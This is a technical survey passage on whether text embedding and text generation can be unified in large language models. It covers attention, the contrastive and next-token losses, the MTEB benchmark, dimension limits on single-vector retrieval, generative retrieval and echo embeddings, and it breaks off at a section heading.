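# Are text embedding and text generation one task? The evidence from large language models

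## What embedding and generation are, and four things "unified" can mean

Text embedding and text generation are two ways of using a language model. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a text. Software compares embeddings to find similar texts, search a collection or sort it into groups. Generation produces new text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, as chatbots, translators and summarisers do. For years engineers built separate models for the two jobs. Muennighoff, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, argued that every text problem can be reduced to embedding or generation, and trained a single model, GritLM, to do both. Their work reflects a broader idea that a network that has learned to predict text has already learned most of what it needs to represent text.

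### One text through a transformer

Nearly all current embedding and generation models are transformers, the network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. A tokenizer splits a sentence such as "The bank raised its rates" into tokens, five if each word gets one. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, adds information about the token's position, and passes the five vectors through a stack of layers. The vector a layer produces for each token position is called a hidden state. The last layer outputs five hidden states, each with 4,096 numbers in GritLM's 7-billion-parameter version.

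Inside a layer, attention mixes information between positions. The layer computes three vectors from each token's hidden state, called a query, a key and a value, and combines them as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack those vectors for all tokens and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ gives a score for every pair of positions. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the token's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately.

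Which positions a token can draw on is a design choice. With bidirectional attention, each token draws on the whole text, so the hidden state for "bank" can reflect the word "rates" and represent the financial sense. Causal attention sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those tokens a weight of zero. "Bank" then draws only on "The" and itself, and only the last token's hidden state can reflect the full sentence.

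Causal attention prevents a model that learns by predicting each next token from seeing that token in advance. In a bidirectional network with several layers, information about that token would leak back through its neighbours. But causal attention also seems to be a handicap for representing text, and Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, called it sub-optimal for sentence-level tasks. BERT uses bidirectional attention and avoids the leak by hiding tokens at 15% of positions, chosen at random, and learning to fill them in from the text on both sides. This is called masked language modelling (MLM), to distinguish it from learning by next-token prediction, or causal language modelling (CLM). By convention, a bidirectional transformer like BERT is called an encoder and a causal one a decoder.

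### Two ways to read the result, and two losses

To generate, the model passes the last token's final hidden state through a language modelling head, a matrix that gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Training minimises the next-token loss, the average negative log-probability of the tokens that really came next:

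$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum. One that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

To embed a text, the system skips the head and pools the hidden states into one vector. It may take their mean, the last one, or, in BERT-family models, the one at a special marker placed before the text. The pooling rule and the attention pattern depend on each other. Under causal attention, the last position is the natural choice, since a mean would include hidden states from early positions, which are computed from only part of the text. To embed, GritLM switches to bidirectional attention and takes the mean.

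Two embeddings $u$ and $v$ are usually compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the vectors' lengths. For vectors of length one it equals the dot product.

Nothing in the next-token loss asks for texts of similar meaning to lie at a small angle, so embedding models get a loss of their own. The contrastive loss, often called InfoNCE, takes a batch of $M$ matching pairs, for instance questions $q_i$ and the passages $d_i$ that answer them:

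$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(q_i,d_i)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(\cos(q_i,d_j)/T)}$$

Here $q_i$ and $d_i$ stand for the embeddings of the two texts. Each question's negatives are simply the passages that belong to the other questions in the batch. These in-batch negatives are cheap, because the model has to embed those passages anyway: a batch of 2,048 pairs, the size used for the 7-billion-parameter GritLM, supplies 2,047 negatives per question. $T$ is the temperature. (In the GRIT formula the corresponding symbol multiplies the similarity, so a temperature of 0.1 appears there as 10.)

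Suppose a question has a similarity of 0.8 to its own passage and of 0.5 and 0.3 to two negatives, and the temperature is 0.1. Dividing the similarities by the temperature gives 8, 5 and 3, whose exponentials are about 2,981, 148 and 20. These sum to 3,149, so the match gets a probability of 2,981/3,149, or about 0.95. The loss is the negative log of that probability, about 0.055. The closer negative gets most of the remaining 5%, so training will mainly push that one away. At a temperature of 1, the same similarities would give the match a probability of only 0.43. A low temperature thus turns modest differences in cosine similarity into large differences in probability, and concentrates training on the negatives most similar to the question.

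Both losses are the negative log-probability of the correct item among alternatives. For generation, the alternatives are the tokens of a fixed vocabulary, and for embedding, they are whole texts.

### Why search stores vectors

A language model can also judge similarity without any embedding. A cross-encoder takes both texts as one input, lets attention run across them, and outputs a score, but it needs a separate pass for each pair. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) gives the example of finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. A cross-encoder needs 49,995,000 passes, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. A bi-encoder embeds each sentence once, in about 5 seconds, and the cosine comparisons take another hundredth of a second. It can also store the vectors, so a new query needs only one pass through the model, whatever the size of the collection.

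Bi-encoders are less accurate than cross-encoders. A cross-encoder can compare two texts word by word, but a bi-encoder computes each text's vector without any information about the other, and a vector of fixed length can represent only a limited number of patterns of relevance. When Reimers and Gurevych tested both kinds on arguments about a debate topic missing from the training data, the cross-encoder's scores had a rank correlation of 57.2 (out of 100) with human ratings, against 50.7 for the bi-encoder. Search systems therefore often use stored vectors to narrow millions of documents to a shortlist, then use a slower cross-encoder, which reads the query together with each candidate, to reorder the list.

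### What MTEB measures

Most comparisons of embedding models use the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (*MTEB*). Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) built it because researchers had been testing their models on one or two kinds of task, most often sentence similarity, which predicts search quality poorly. In the first MTEB results, a supervised version of SimCSE scored 79.1 on similarity and 21.8 on retrieval, while GTR-Base, which was trained for search, scored 77.1 and 44.7.

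The full benchmark had 58 datasets in eight task types. The English part has 56 datasets in seven types, because it excludes matching translations across languages. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) later cut these to 41 datasets for English version 2.

| Task type | What the evaluation does with the embeddings | Main score | Datasets, original | Datasets, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
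| Classification | Trains a logistic regression on them to predict labels | Accuracy | 12 | 8 |
| Clustering | Groups them with k-means and compares the groups with the true labels | V-measure | 11 | 8 |
| Pair classification | Decides from cosine similarity whether two texts are, say, duplicates | Average precision | 3 | 3 |
| Reranking | Orders a short list of texts by relevance to a query | Mean average precision | 4 | 2 |
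| Retrieval | Finds the relevant documents in a whole corpus | nDCG@10 | 15 | 10 |
| Semantic textual similarity | Correlates cosine similarities with human ratings | Spearman correlation | 10 | 9 |
| Summarisation | Scores machine summaries by closeness to human ones and correlates the scores with human judgements | Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 |

The retrieval score needs a formula. nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, looks at the first ten results and gives less credit to relevant documents further down:

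$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{the best DCG@10 possible}}$$

where $rel_i$ is the relevance grade of the result at rank $i$. If a query has one relevant document, the score is 1 when the model ranks it first, 0.63 when second, 0.5 when third, and 0 anywhere below tenth. The benchmark averages over queries and multiplies by 100.

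Scores from the two English versions can't be compared directly. Version 2 has fewer tasks, and the remaining ones are often smaller. For the large retrieval sets, Enevoldsen and colleagues kept at most 1,000 queries, along with the 250 documents per query that a group of existing systems ranked highest. They dropped tasks whose results could be predicted from the other tasks. They also removed MS MARCO and Natural Questions, two search datasets that many developers train on, to test models on unfamiliar data. Across the models they ran, the rankings on the two versions correlate at 0.90, so the overall order is similar, but models with close scores can switch places. GritLM's 7-billion-parameter model leads E5-Mistral, another embedding model built from Mistral 7B, by 66.8 to 66.6 on the original version and trails it by 66.4 to 67.0 on version 2. Adding a constant would not convert the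 scores either, because E5-Mistral's score rose while that of the small model all-mpnet-base-v2 fell from 57.8 to 56.0.

Even a single version of the benchmark has two averages. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) explains that "Mean (Task)" weights every dataset equally, while "Mean (Task Type)" averages within each type first, so the one summarisation dataset counts as much as all ten retrieval datasets together. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) report in *Maintaining MTEB* that the top models on the original English version got there by training on benchmark tasks. The leaderboard now shows a "zero-shot score", the share of benchmark datasets a model did not train on, next to the results. E5-Mistral's is 95% on version 2.

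### How encoders and generators came apart

In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained the first GPT, a decoder, on next-token prediction and then fine-tuned it (trained it further on labelled examples) for classification, similarity and question answering. Within months BERT, which used bidirectional attention, beat it on the same kinds of task, though BERT had also trained on more text. Encoders became the standard choice for analysing text, but they needed fine-tuning to give good embeddings. Reimers and Gurevych found that averaging BERT's untuned output scored 54.8 on seven similarity datasets, below the 61.3 of GloVe, an older method with one fixed vector per word. Their Sentence-BERT, fine-tuned on sentence pairs, scored 74.9 and set the pattern for later embedding models. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019),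 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, instead treated every task they studied as generation with their model T5. Large decoders then came to dominate generation, and by 2024 they were used for embedding too. Cao (2024), in *Recent advances in universal text embeddings*, found that BERT-style encoders and large language models were the two most popular backbones (the pretrained models from which developers make embedding models) near the top of MTEB.

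### Four claims

People who say that embedding and generation are one task, or that one model unifies them, may mean any of four things. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

The reduction claim, that every text task is either embedding or generation, is close to true by construction. Generation alone can handle even similarity ratings. Raffel and colleagues rounded each rating in a dataset to the nearest 0.2 and trained T5 to write it out as a string such as "2.6". But T5 reads both sentences together to produce that string, as a cross-encoder does, so it produces no representation of either sentence that can be stored and reused in later comparisons. A model could in principle write out an embedding digit by digit, but Muennighoff, Su and colleagues reject this as impractical because an embedding has so many numbers and they must be so precise. Embedding therefore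 remains a second category more for practical reasons than logical ones. Only a text task that neither format could express would refute the claim, and such a task is hard to think of. The claim concerns the format of inputs and outputs, so it doesn't settle whether any one network does both jobs well.

The transfer claim, that generative pretraining gives a model what it needs to become a strong text encoder, can be tested. Radford and colleagues pursued an early form of this idea when they set out to learn "a universal representation that transfers with little adaptation". The claim gains support if a decoder, after light contrastive training, matches a masked-pretrained encoder of the same size that had the same pretraining text and the same fine-tuning. It loses support if the encoder stays ahead under those conditions, or if the decoder catches up only after so much contrastive training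 that its pretraining hardly matters. Poor embeddings from a decoder with no further training do not refute the claim, because it concerns how well the model embeds text after adaptation. A decoder at the top of a leaderboard does not establish it either, because that decoder may simply be larger or have seen more data.

A decoder could pass that test and still lose its ability to write. The coexistence claim is that one set of weights can do both tasks as well as two specialised models, which would exclude that outcome. To test it, researchers train one model on the contrastive and next-token losses together, and two controls, from the same backbone, on one loss each. If the joint model matches the embedding-only control on embedding and the generation-only control on generation, the claim holds for that setup; GRIT reported such a match. If the joint model is clearly worse than either control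 at that control's task, the result counts against the claim, even if the model outscores every rival from other laboratories. Small gaps are weak evidence either way. Raffel and colleagues trained one baseline ten times, and its average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, so a difference of a few tenths between single runs may be chance.

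The most ambitious claim, reinforcement, is that learning or doing one of the tasks makes a model better at the other. The first GPT gave only a hint of this. Radford and colleagues kept the next-token loss, at half weight, while fine-tuning for other tasks, and report that this improved generalisation and sped up learning, but those tasks ended in a label rather than an embedding. Direct support would be a joint model that beats a single-task control, or embeddings that improve when the model first writes something about the text. The control has to be fair, because a joint model processes two streams of data at every step and might do better only because of the extra training. The effect could also run in one direction, with generation improving embedding but not the reverse. A joint model that only matches its controls would support coexistence but not reinforcement.

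## What theory says about turning a text predictor into a text encoder

Under the reduction claim, every text task is either embedding or generation, and most can be done either way. MTEB's classification tasks start from embeddings, but a generative model can write the label instead. A relevance score can be the cosine similarity between query and document embeddings, or a log-probability that a language model computes from the query and the document together.

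### Search without embeddings

Generative retrieval searches a large collection by generating text, without stored vectors. The model takes a query and generates an identifier for a relevant document, such as its title, a string of code numbers or a phrase that occurs in it. At each step the software allows only tokens that continue some valid identifier, so the output always points to a real document. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, with the identifier as the text to predict.

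In the simplest version of generative retrieval, each document's identifier is a single token. The model scores every document in one step by taking the dot product of its last hidden state with a vector for each document's token. Embedding search uses the same calculation, as *Generative Retrieval as Dense Retrieval* (2023) points out. But an embedding model computes the document vectors from the documents' text, while this kind of generative retriever starts with random vectors and learns them in training.

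Generative retrieval confirms that the distinction between embedding and generation is a practical one, though the practical difference is large. An embedding model can add a new document in one pass, while a retriever that learns its document vectors needs more training. Writing out a 4,096-number embedding as digits, at five tokens per number, would take about 20,000 generation steps. Whether a network trained to generate can also embed well depends on what information next-token training puts into its hidden states.

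### What a next-token predictor has to remember

One argument for the transfer claim runs as follows. To predict text well, a model has to keep whatever in the past bears on the future, and much of that is what people call meaning. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, made the argument precise with an idea from statistics. A summary $s$ of a sequence is predictive sufficient if it predicts the next item as well as the full sequence does:

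$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})=p(x_{n+1}\mid s(x_{1:n}))$$

A language model computes its prediction from the last hidden state alone, so in a perfect predictor that state must be such a summary. The equation doesn't reveal what the summary contains. Zhang, Li and Griffiths worked that out for three kinds of data:

- **Independent draws from one distribution.** If the items come from a bell curve with unknown mean and spread, the state should hold the statistics that determine both, such as the average and variance so far.
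- **Hidden states that change over time.** In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state produces each symbol and then moves to another state at random. The model's vector should hold the probability of each possible next state.
- **A fixed list of hypotheses.** If the items are points from one of 784 possible rectangles, the vector should hold the probability of each rectangle.

They trained small three-layer transformers on synthetic data of each kind, then fitted probes, which are simple models that estimate a chosen quantity from the hidden state. For the hidden Markov data, a linear probe identified the most likely next state with 90.8% accuracy. Its accuracy was 59.8% for the state on the single most probable path, which prediction doesn't require, although part of that gap is unavoidable because the path also depends on later symbols. With 50 points, the probe identified the right rectangle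 99.5% of the time on an even grid and 88.5% on an uneven one. The networks did not achieve this by memorising their input. In the bell-curve experiment, the tenth item could be recovered perfectly from the vector at its position, but the nine before it only roughly.

These results support a limited version of the argument. The data came from known processes with a single simple step between the hidden cause and the observed item, and no one can write down such a process for English. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present. That isn't enough for search, because cosine similarity is computed without a trained probe to pick out the relevant part.

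In the three cases, a summary that predicts the next item perfectly also holds what is needed to predict all later ones, but in ordinary text it may not. Near the end of a detective novel, after "he slowly shook his", the next word is almost certainly "head", and the last hidden state can predict it without holding any information about the murder. This doesn't hurt a transformer's later predictions, because later tokens can attend directly to the earlier pages. But if that last state is used as an embedding of the novel, it may capture very little of the plot.

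### One softmax, two geometries

The two training losses look closer than the two tasks do. Write $h_x$ for the last hidden state of a text $x$ and $w_v$ for the language modelling head's vector for token $v$. Write $e_q$ and $e_d$ for the length-one embeddings of a query and a document, so that their dot product is their cosine. Then

$$P(v\mid x)=\frac{\exp(h_x\cdot w_v)}{\sum_{v'}\exp(h_x\cdot w_{v'})},\qquad P(d\mid q)=\frac{\exp(e_q\cdot e_d/T)}{\sum_{d'}\exp(e_q\cdot e_{d'}/T)}$$

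Replacing vocabulary tokens with documents turns the first formula into the second, apart from the temperature and the fixed lengths. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) accordingly treats GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and a contrastive image model as members of one mathematical family.

However, the sum in next-token prediction covers the whole vocabulary, while the sum in the contrastive loss covers only the batch. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a corpus of $N$ documents and $K$ randomly sampled candidates, estimating from the batch overstates the log-probability of the right document by about $\log(N/K)$. With a million documents and 2,048 candidates, that is about 6.2, a factor of nearly 500 in probability. The error is the same for all of a query's documents,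 so it doesn't reorder them by itself, but training on more negatives did improve the rankings in the paper's experiments.

A more important difference for embedding is what each loss compares. The contrastive loss compares one text with another. The next-token loss compares a text only with vocabulary vectors, and two texts of unlike meaning can need the same token:

- "The opposite of hot is"
- "She stayed in bed because she had caught a"

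Both probably continue with "cold", so next-token training pushes both last states towards the vector for "cold". An embedding should keep them apart. The reverse happens with a sentence and its translation:

- "The train is late."
- "Le train est en retard."

An English sentence and its French translation mean the same, but the next word will probably be English after one and French after the other. A good multilingual embedding puts the two sentences close together, but a state that predicts the next token well has to separate them. The paper on ULME, a later joint-training method, argues from this kind of conflict that one state cannot serve both readouts.

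Even where the two aims agree, the next-token loss doesn't determine the angles between hidden states. Suppose two texts have the states (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. If we multiply the first number in every hidden state by 3 and divide the first number in every vocabulary vector by 3, the dot products between states and vocabulary vectors stay the same, and so do the predictions and the loss. But the states become (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. In general, the predictions fix the states only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch or shear the space but loses no information. (If two models' predictions are merely close, their states can differ even more.) A trained linear classifier can undo such a map, but cosine similarity can't. A language model could hold the right information about two texts and still give them a misleading similarity. This is a reason to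 expect that some contrastive training is necessary, and perhaps that a little will help a lot.

### What a single vector cannot rank

Contrastive training can change the angles, but no training can remove a limit shared by all search systems that give each text one vector. The scores of all queries against all documents form a matrix with one row per query. If the embeddings have $d$ dimensions and the score is a dot product, this matrix has rank at most $d$, whatever network produced the embeddings. That means at most $d$ of its rows are independent, and the rest are combinations of them.

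Take three documents, A, B and C, and three queries, each with a different pair of relevant documents. The relevance matrix $R$ has a 1 wherever a document is relevant. Place the documents on a circle 120 degrees apart and each query midway between its two documents, and the cosines give the score matrix $S$:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&-1\\-1&0.5&0.5\\0.5&-1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

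Every relevant document scores higher than every irrelevant one, so two dimensions are enough for three documents. One dimension is too few, because on a line a query can only rank documents from left to right or from right to left, so the outer two can never be the top two. A fourth document brings the number of pairs to six. On a circle, the two documents nearest to any point are always neighbours, so at most four of the six pairs can be the top two. Three dimensions are enough for all six pairs, with the documents at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

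The sign-rank of a relevance matrix is the smallest rank of any matrix with positive entries where the relevance matrix has a 1 and negative entries where it has a 0. For the three-document example it is 2. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of dimensions needed to rank every relevant document first is either the sign-rank or one less. A construction from 1985 shows that the sign-rank is at most $2k$ when no query has more than $k$ relevant documents, however large the collection. But the construction needs unlimited numerical precision, because the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents can be almost equal.

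Weller and colleagues therefore rest their current argument on a margin. They require each relevant document to outscore each irrelevant one by at least $2\gamma$, and some query to exist for every possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$. Two queries for different sets must disagree about some pair of documents, by $2\gamma$ in each direction, which forces the query vectors to lie at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries then don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Comparing volumes gives

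$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

With a million documents and $\gamma=0.1$, this requires at least 12 dimensions for sets of 2, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The true requirement is higher. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, with no language model or text involved, 45 dimensions were no longer enough for all pairs once there were 626 documents. A curve fitted to such results puts the limit for 4,096 dimensions at 250 million documents, though the results stop at 45 dimensions. These figures also assume that every possible set must be retrievable, and no real group of users asks for every set.

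### LIMIT and the dispute over what it measures

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to show the problem in plain language. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing just under 50 things a person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes Quokkas?", each with two right answers. All the answers come from the same 46 people, paired in nearly every possible way. The table shows the percentage of relevant documents that each system found in its top 2 or top 100. BM25 is a classic method that matches exact words, and GTE-ModernColBERT stores one vector per token.

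| System | Full set, top 2 | Full set, top 100 | Only the 46 documents, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (Llama 3 8B) | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM 7B | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 1.3 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic L v2 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

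The single-vector models perform very poorly, but too few dimensions can't be the whole reason. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that five dimensions are enough in principle when each query has two relevant documents. Weller and colleagues' optimised vectors solve the 46-document version in 12 dimensions, and GritLM's have 4,096.

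Fine-tuning results conflict on whether the models do poorly simply because they have never seen such lists. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar data with different items, and recall in the top 10 reached only 2.8%, so they rejected this explanation. S and colleagues split the LIMIT data at random into training and test sets, and a single-vector model's recall in the top 10 rose from about 1% to about 40%. Their split may have made the test easier by letting items recur, but a multi-vector model reached 98% after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also reduced the single-vector model's recall on MS MARCO, an ordinary search dataset, by more than 40%, compared with about 1% for the multi-vector model.

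Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two possible causes. They froze the document vectors and, for each query, searched for the vector that would rank its relevant documents first. On nearly all of the 20 datasets, these ideal query vectors recovered over 95% of the relevant documents, even when the documents were embedded by DistilBERT, a small encoder with 768 dimensions. Trained query encoders recovered far fewer on new queries. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that take reasoning to match with documents, fine-tuned DistilBERT and Qwen3-Embedding-4B found 96% and 98% of the relevant documents for training queries but only 15% and 25% for new ones. The results for ideal vectors somewhat overstate what single vectors can achieve, because the search for each one used the right answers. But they show that the arrangement of the document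 vectors was seldom the obstacle.

They also prove that the obstacle can be severe. In a retrieval task they constructed, a small network could answer every query perfectly, but any learner that uses only aggregate statistics of its training data needs exponentially many of those statistics to beat chance. Standard gradient training is such a learner under certain conditions. Nobody has shown that real search tasks resemble this one.

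The transfer claim depends more on how well a model learns to place new queries than on the dimension bound. The bound applies equally to an encoder and a decoder with embeddings of the same size, so it cannot favour either, but the kind of pretraining could make a real difference to that learning. Adding dimensions does not reliably help. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports diminishing returns on tasks like those in training and sometimes worse results on others.

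### Several vectors, or reading both texts together

A multi-vector model such as ColBERT keeps one vector per token. To score a document, it matches each query vector with the most similar document vector and averages the results:

$$\text{score}(Q,P)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\max_{p\in P}\,q\cdot p$$

In June 2026, Jayaram's *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* proved that single vectors can need exponentially more dimensions to approximate multi-vector scores. But search only needs the right order, and *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) showed that single vectors of modest dimension can order Jayaram's own example correctly. In August, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues gave a different example in which the limitation applies to ordering too.

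Agarwal and colleagues consider queries that combine $m$ requirements, each of which a document can meet in any of several ways, like a shopper's request for a coat that is black or navy, and wool or linen. With multiple vectors, one query vector can stand for each requirement. The maximum then shows whether the document meets that requirement in any accepted way, and the average reaches its top value only if the document meets them all. A single dot product adds up the evidence, so a document that matches two colours may outscore one that matches a colour and a fabric. They prove that in their example, single vectors need a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with $m$, while the total size of the multi-vector representation grows only as $m^6$.

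The theorem describes growth rates and is of little use at practical sizes, since its formula requires about 770 million vectors per document for even two requirements. It also requires a perfect ordering, and it is not known whether the gap remains if a few mistakes are allowed. For more practical evidence, the team built ANDOR, a benchmark of 50,000 invented products with queries of this form. They fine-tuned Jina Embeddings v4, which can output either one vector or many from the same network, in both modes together. The multi-vector mode found about twice as many relevant products in its top two results as the single-vector mode. Since each test query has only two relevant products, five dimensions would again be enough in principle. The benchmark therefore shows a gap in what the two modes learned with the same backbone and data, but doesn't confirm the theorem.

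The rank limit also doesn't apply to generative retrieval if the identifiers are longer than one token. The model computes a new hidden state after each token it writes, so the probability of the whole identifier is not a single dot product. Zhang and colleagues prove that a large enough generative retriever can approximate any pattern of relevance over a fixed collection, but they add that such systems don't consistently beat embeddings in practice.

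*Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (Bracher and Vakulenko, 2026) tested two systems on LIMIT, SEAL and MINDER, which use phrases from the documents as identifiers. Without any training on LIMIT, they found 92% and 96% of the relevant documents in their top two results. Much of this may come from exact word matching, since BM25, which relies on it, reaches 86%. Bracher and Vakulenko then added 46 documents that mention the same items as the relevant ones but no longer state that the person likes them. Averaged over three versions of the dataset, MINDER fell to 60% and BM25 to 25%. Picking two at random from the four documents that contain the right item would give 50%, so MINDER was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing documents that say a person likes an item from those that only mention it.

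Reading the query and the document together, as a cross-encoder does, avoids the bottleneck. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, and it answered every question correctly. The best embedding model they tested found 54% of the relevant documents in the same set.

A model that can both embed and generate can shortlist documents using its embeddings and then reorder them without a second model. When Muennighoff and colleagues had GritLM reorder its own top 10 results, its score improved on 14 of 15 retrieval datasets, though the average rose only from 57.4 to 57.9. Reordering can't recover a document that is missing from the shortlist, and on the full LIMIT set, GritLM's top 100 contains only 13% of the relevant documents.

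## Embeddings taken from language models without further training

The simplest way to test what a model's hidden states encode after next-token training is to pool them and use the result as an embedding. In the GRIT paper, Muennighoff and colleagues did this with several generative models, using a mean that gives later positions more weight. The table shows the models' scores on the original English MTEB. The last three rows give comparison scores for untuned BERT and GloVe, both from the first MTEB results of Muennighoff and colleagues, and for E5-Mistral, which is Mistral 7B after contrastive training.

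| Model | Average | Retrieval | Similarity | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 35.6 | 9.0 | 49.1 | 60.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.5 | 13.2 | 57.4 | 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 43.7 | 16.3 | 63.4 | 67.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.2 | 19.8 | 60.9 | 66.2 |
| BERT, untuned | 38.3 | 10.6 | 54.4 | 61.7 |
| GloVe | 42.0 | 21.6 | 61.9 | 57.3 |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 66.6 | 56.9 | 84.6 | 78.5 |

These results are from 2024, and the language models tested are now old. The untuned generators do about as badly as untuned BERT, and none of them matches GloVe on retrieval, even though GloVe gives a word the same vector in every context. The models that are better at generation don't produce better embeddings either. On the GRIT paper's generative tasks, Llama 2 70B averaged 46.4, Mistral 7B 41.1 and GPT-J 13.3, the reverse of their order on embedding.

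These embeddings do worst at retrieval. Mistral 7B's raw hidden states reach less than a quarter of E5-Mistral's retrieval score, but four-fifths of its classification score. A classifier trained on the embeddings helps the classification score, while retrieval compares embeddings only by cosine similarity.

Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and GPT-J differ in much besides size, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of scale. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison in *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, averaging the hidden states of eight decoders from the OPT family, which ranged from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On seven similarity datasets, the smallest model scored 50.9 and the largest 49.4, and none of the others scored above 52.8.

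### Why early tokens mislead

Causal attention is part of the problem. Each hidden state reflects only the text up to that point, so a mean includes many states that reflect only a fragment of the text. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, illustrate this with the query "She loves summer but dislikes the heat". They compare it with "She loves summer for the warm evenings", which has a different meaning, and "Summer is her favorite but not the temp.", which has nearly the same meaning. The words "She loves summer" get identical hidden states in the first two sentences, which makes their means too similar.

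To isolate the effect, they had GPT-4 write groups of three sentences with an identical first part: a query, a sentence whose second part paraphrases the query's, and a sentence whose second part means something else. They then averaged the hidden states over only the shared first part. With ordinary embeddings from any causal model, that part has the same hidden states in all three sentences, so the query's cosine similarity to each of the other two is exactly 1 and the embeddings can't be used to distinguish the paraphrase. Any difference between the two similarities must come from information about the second part reaching the hidden states of the first.

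Another comparison used whole sentences, with the mean of Mistral 7B's hidden states as the embedding. Ordinary embeddings did poorly when the two candidate sentences began alike and differed only later, but did well when the difference came at the start.

The last token's hidden state can draw on the full text. It did well on the sentences that began alike, but no longer did once Springer and colleagues added one random token to the end of each. On real data, a subset of MTEB, it scored 32.5, while the mean of all the tokens' hidden states scored 45.9.

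### Repeating the text

Their remedy, echo embeddings, leaves the model and its causal attention unchanged:

1. Put the text $x$ into a prompt twice, for example "Rewrite the sentence: $x$, rewritten sentence: $x$".
2. Run the model over the whole prompt once. It generates nothing, because the prompt already contains the second copy.
3. Discard the hidden states of the first copy and average those of the second.

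Every token in the second copy comes after the whole first copy, so the representation of even its first word can include information from the end of the text. On the shared-prefix test, the paraphrase now usually had the higher cosine similarity.

On the MTEB subset, echo embeddings raised Mistral 7B's average score from 45.9 to 55.1. Its similarity score rose from 57.0 to 72.4, but its retrieval score rose only from 20.4 to 23.6. Echo embeddings make the prompt twice as long, which doubles the compute needed to embed each text.

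The gain depends heavily on the model. In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) tested the method on all 56 English datasets. It raised Mistral 7B's score from 42.5 to 50.3, but Llama 2 7B's only from 44.5 to 45.4 and Llama 3 8B's from 44.0 to 45.3. Llama 3 8B's retrieval score fell from 15.2 to 12.6.

Echo embeddings still perform poorly on retrieval with newer backbones. In *LLM2VEC-GEN*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026) tested them on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using version 2 of the benchmark. Retrieval scores were 4.4, 7.6 and 6.8, compared with 34.9, 41.1 and 42.7 for the same models after LLM2Vec, a short adaptation without labelled data. The main comparison has no baseline without repetition, so it doesn't show whether repeating the text helped or hurt. Giving early tokens access to the rest of the text corrects a real fault but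 is far from enough for retrieval.

### Asking for one word

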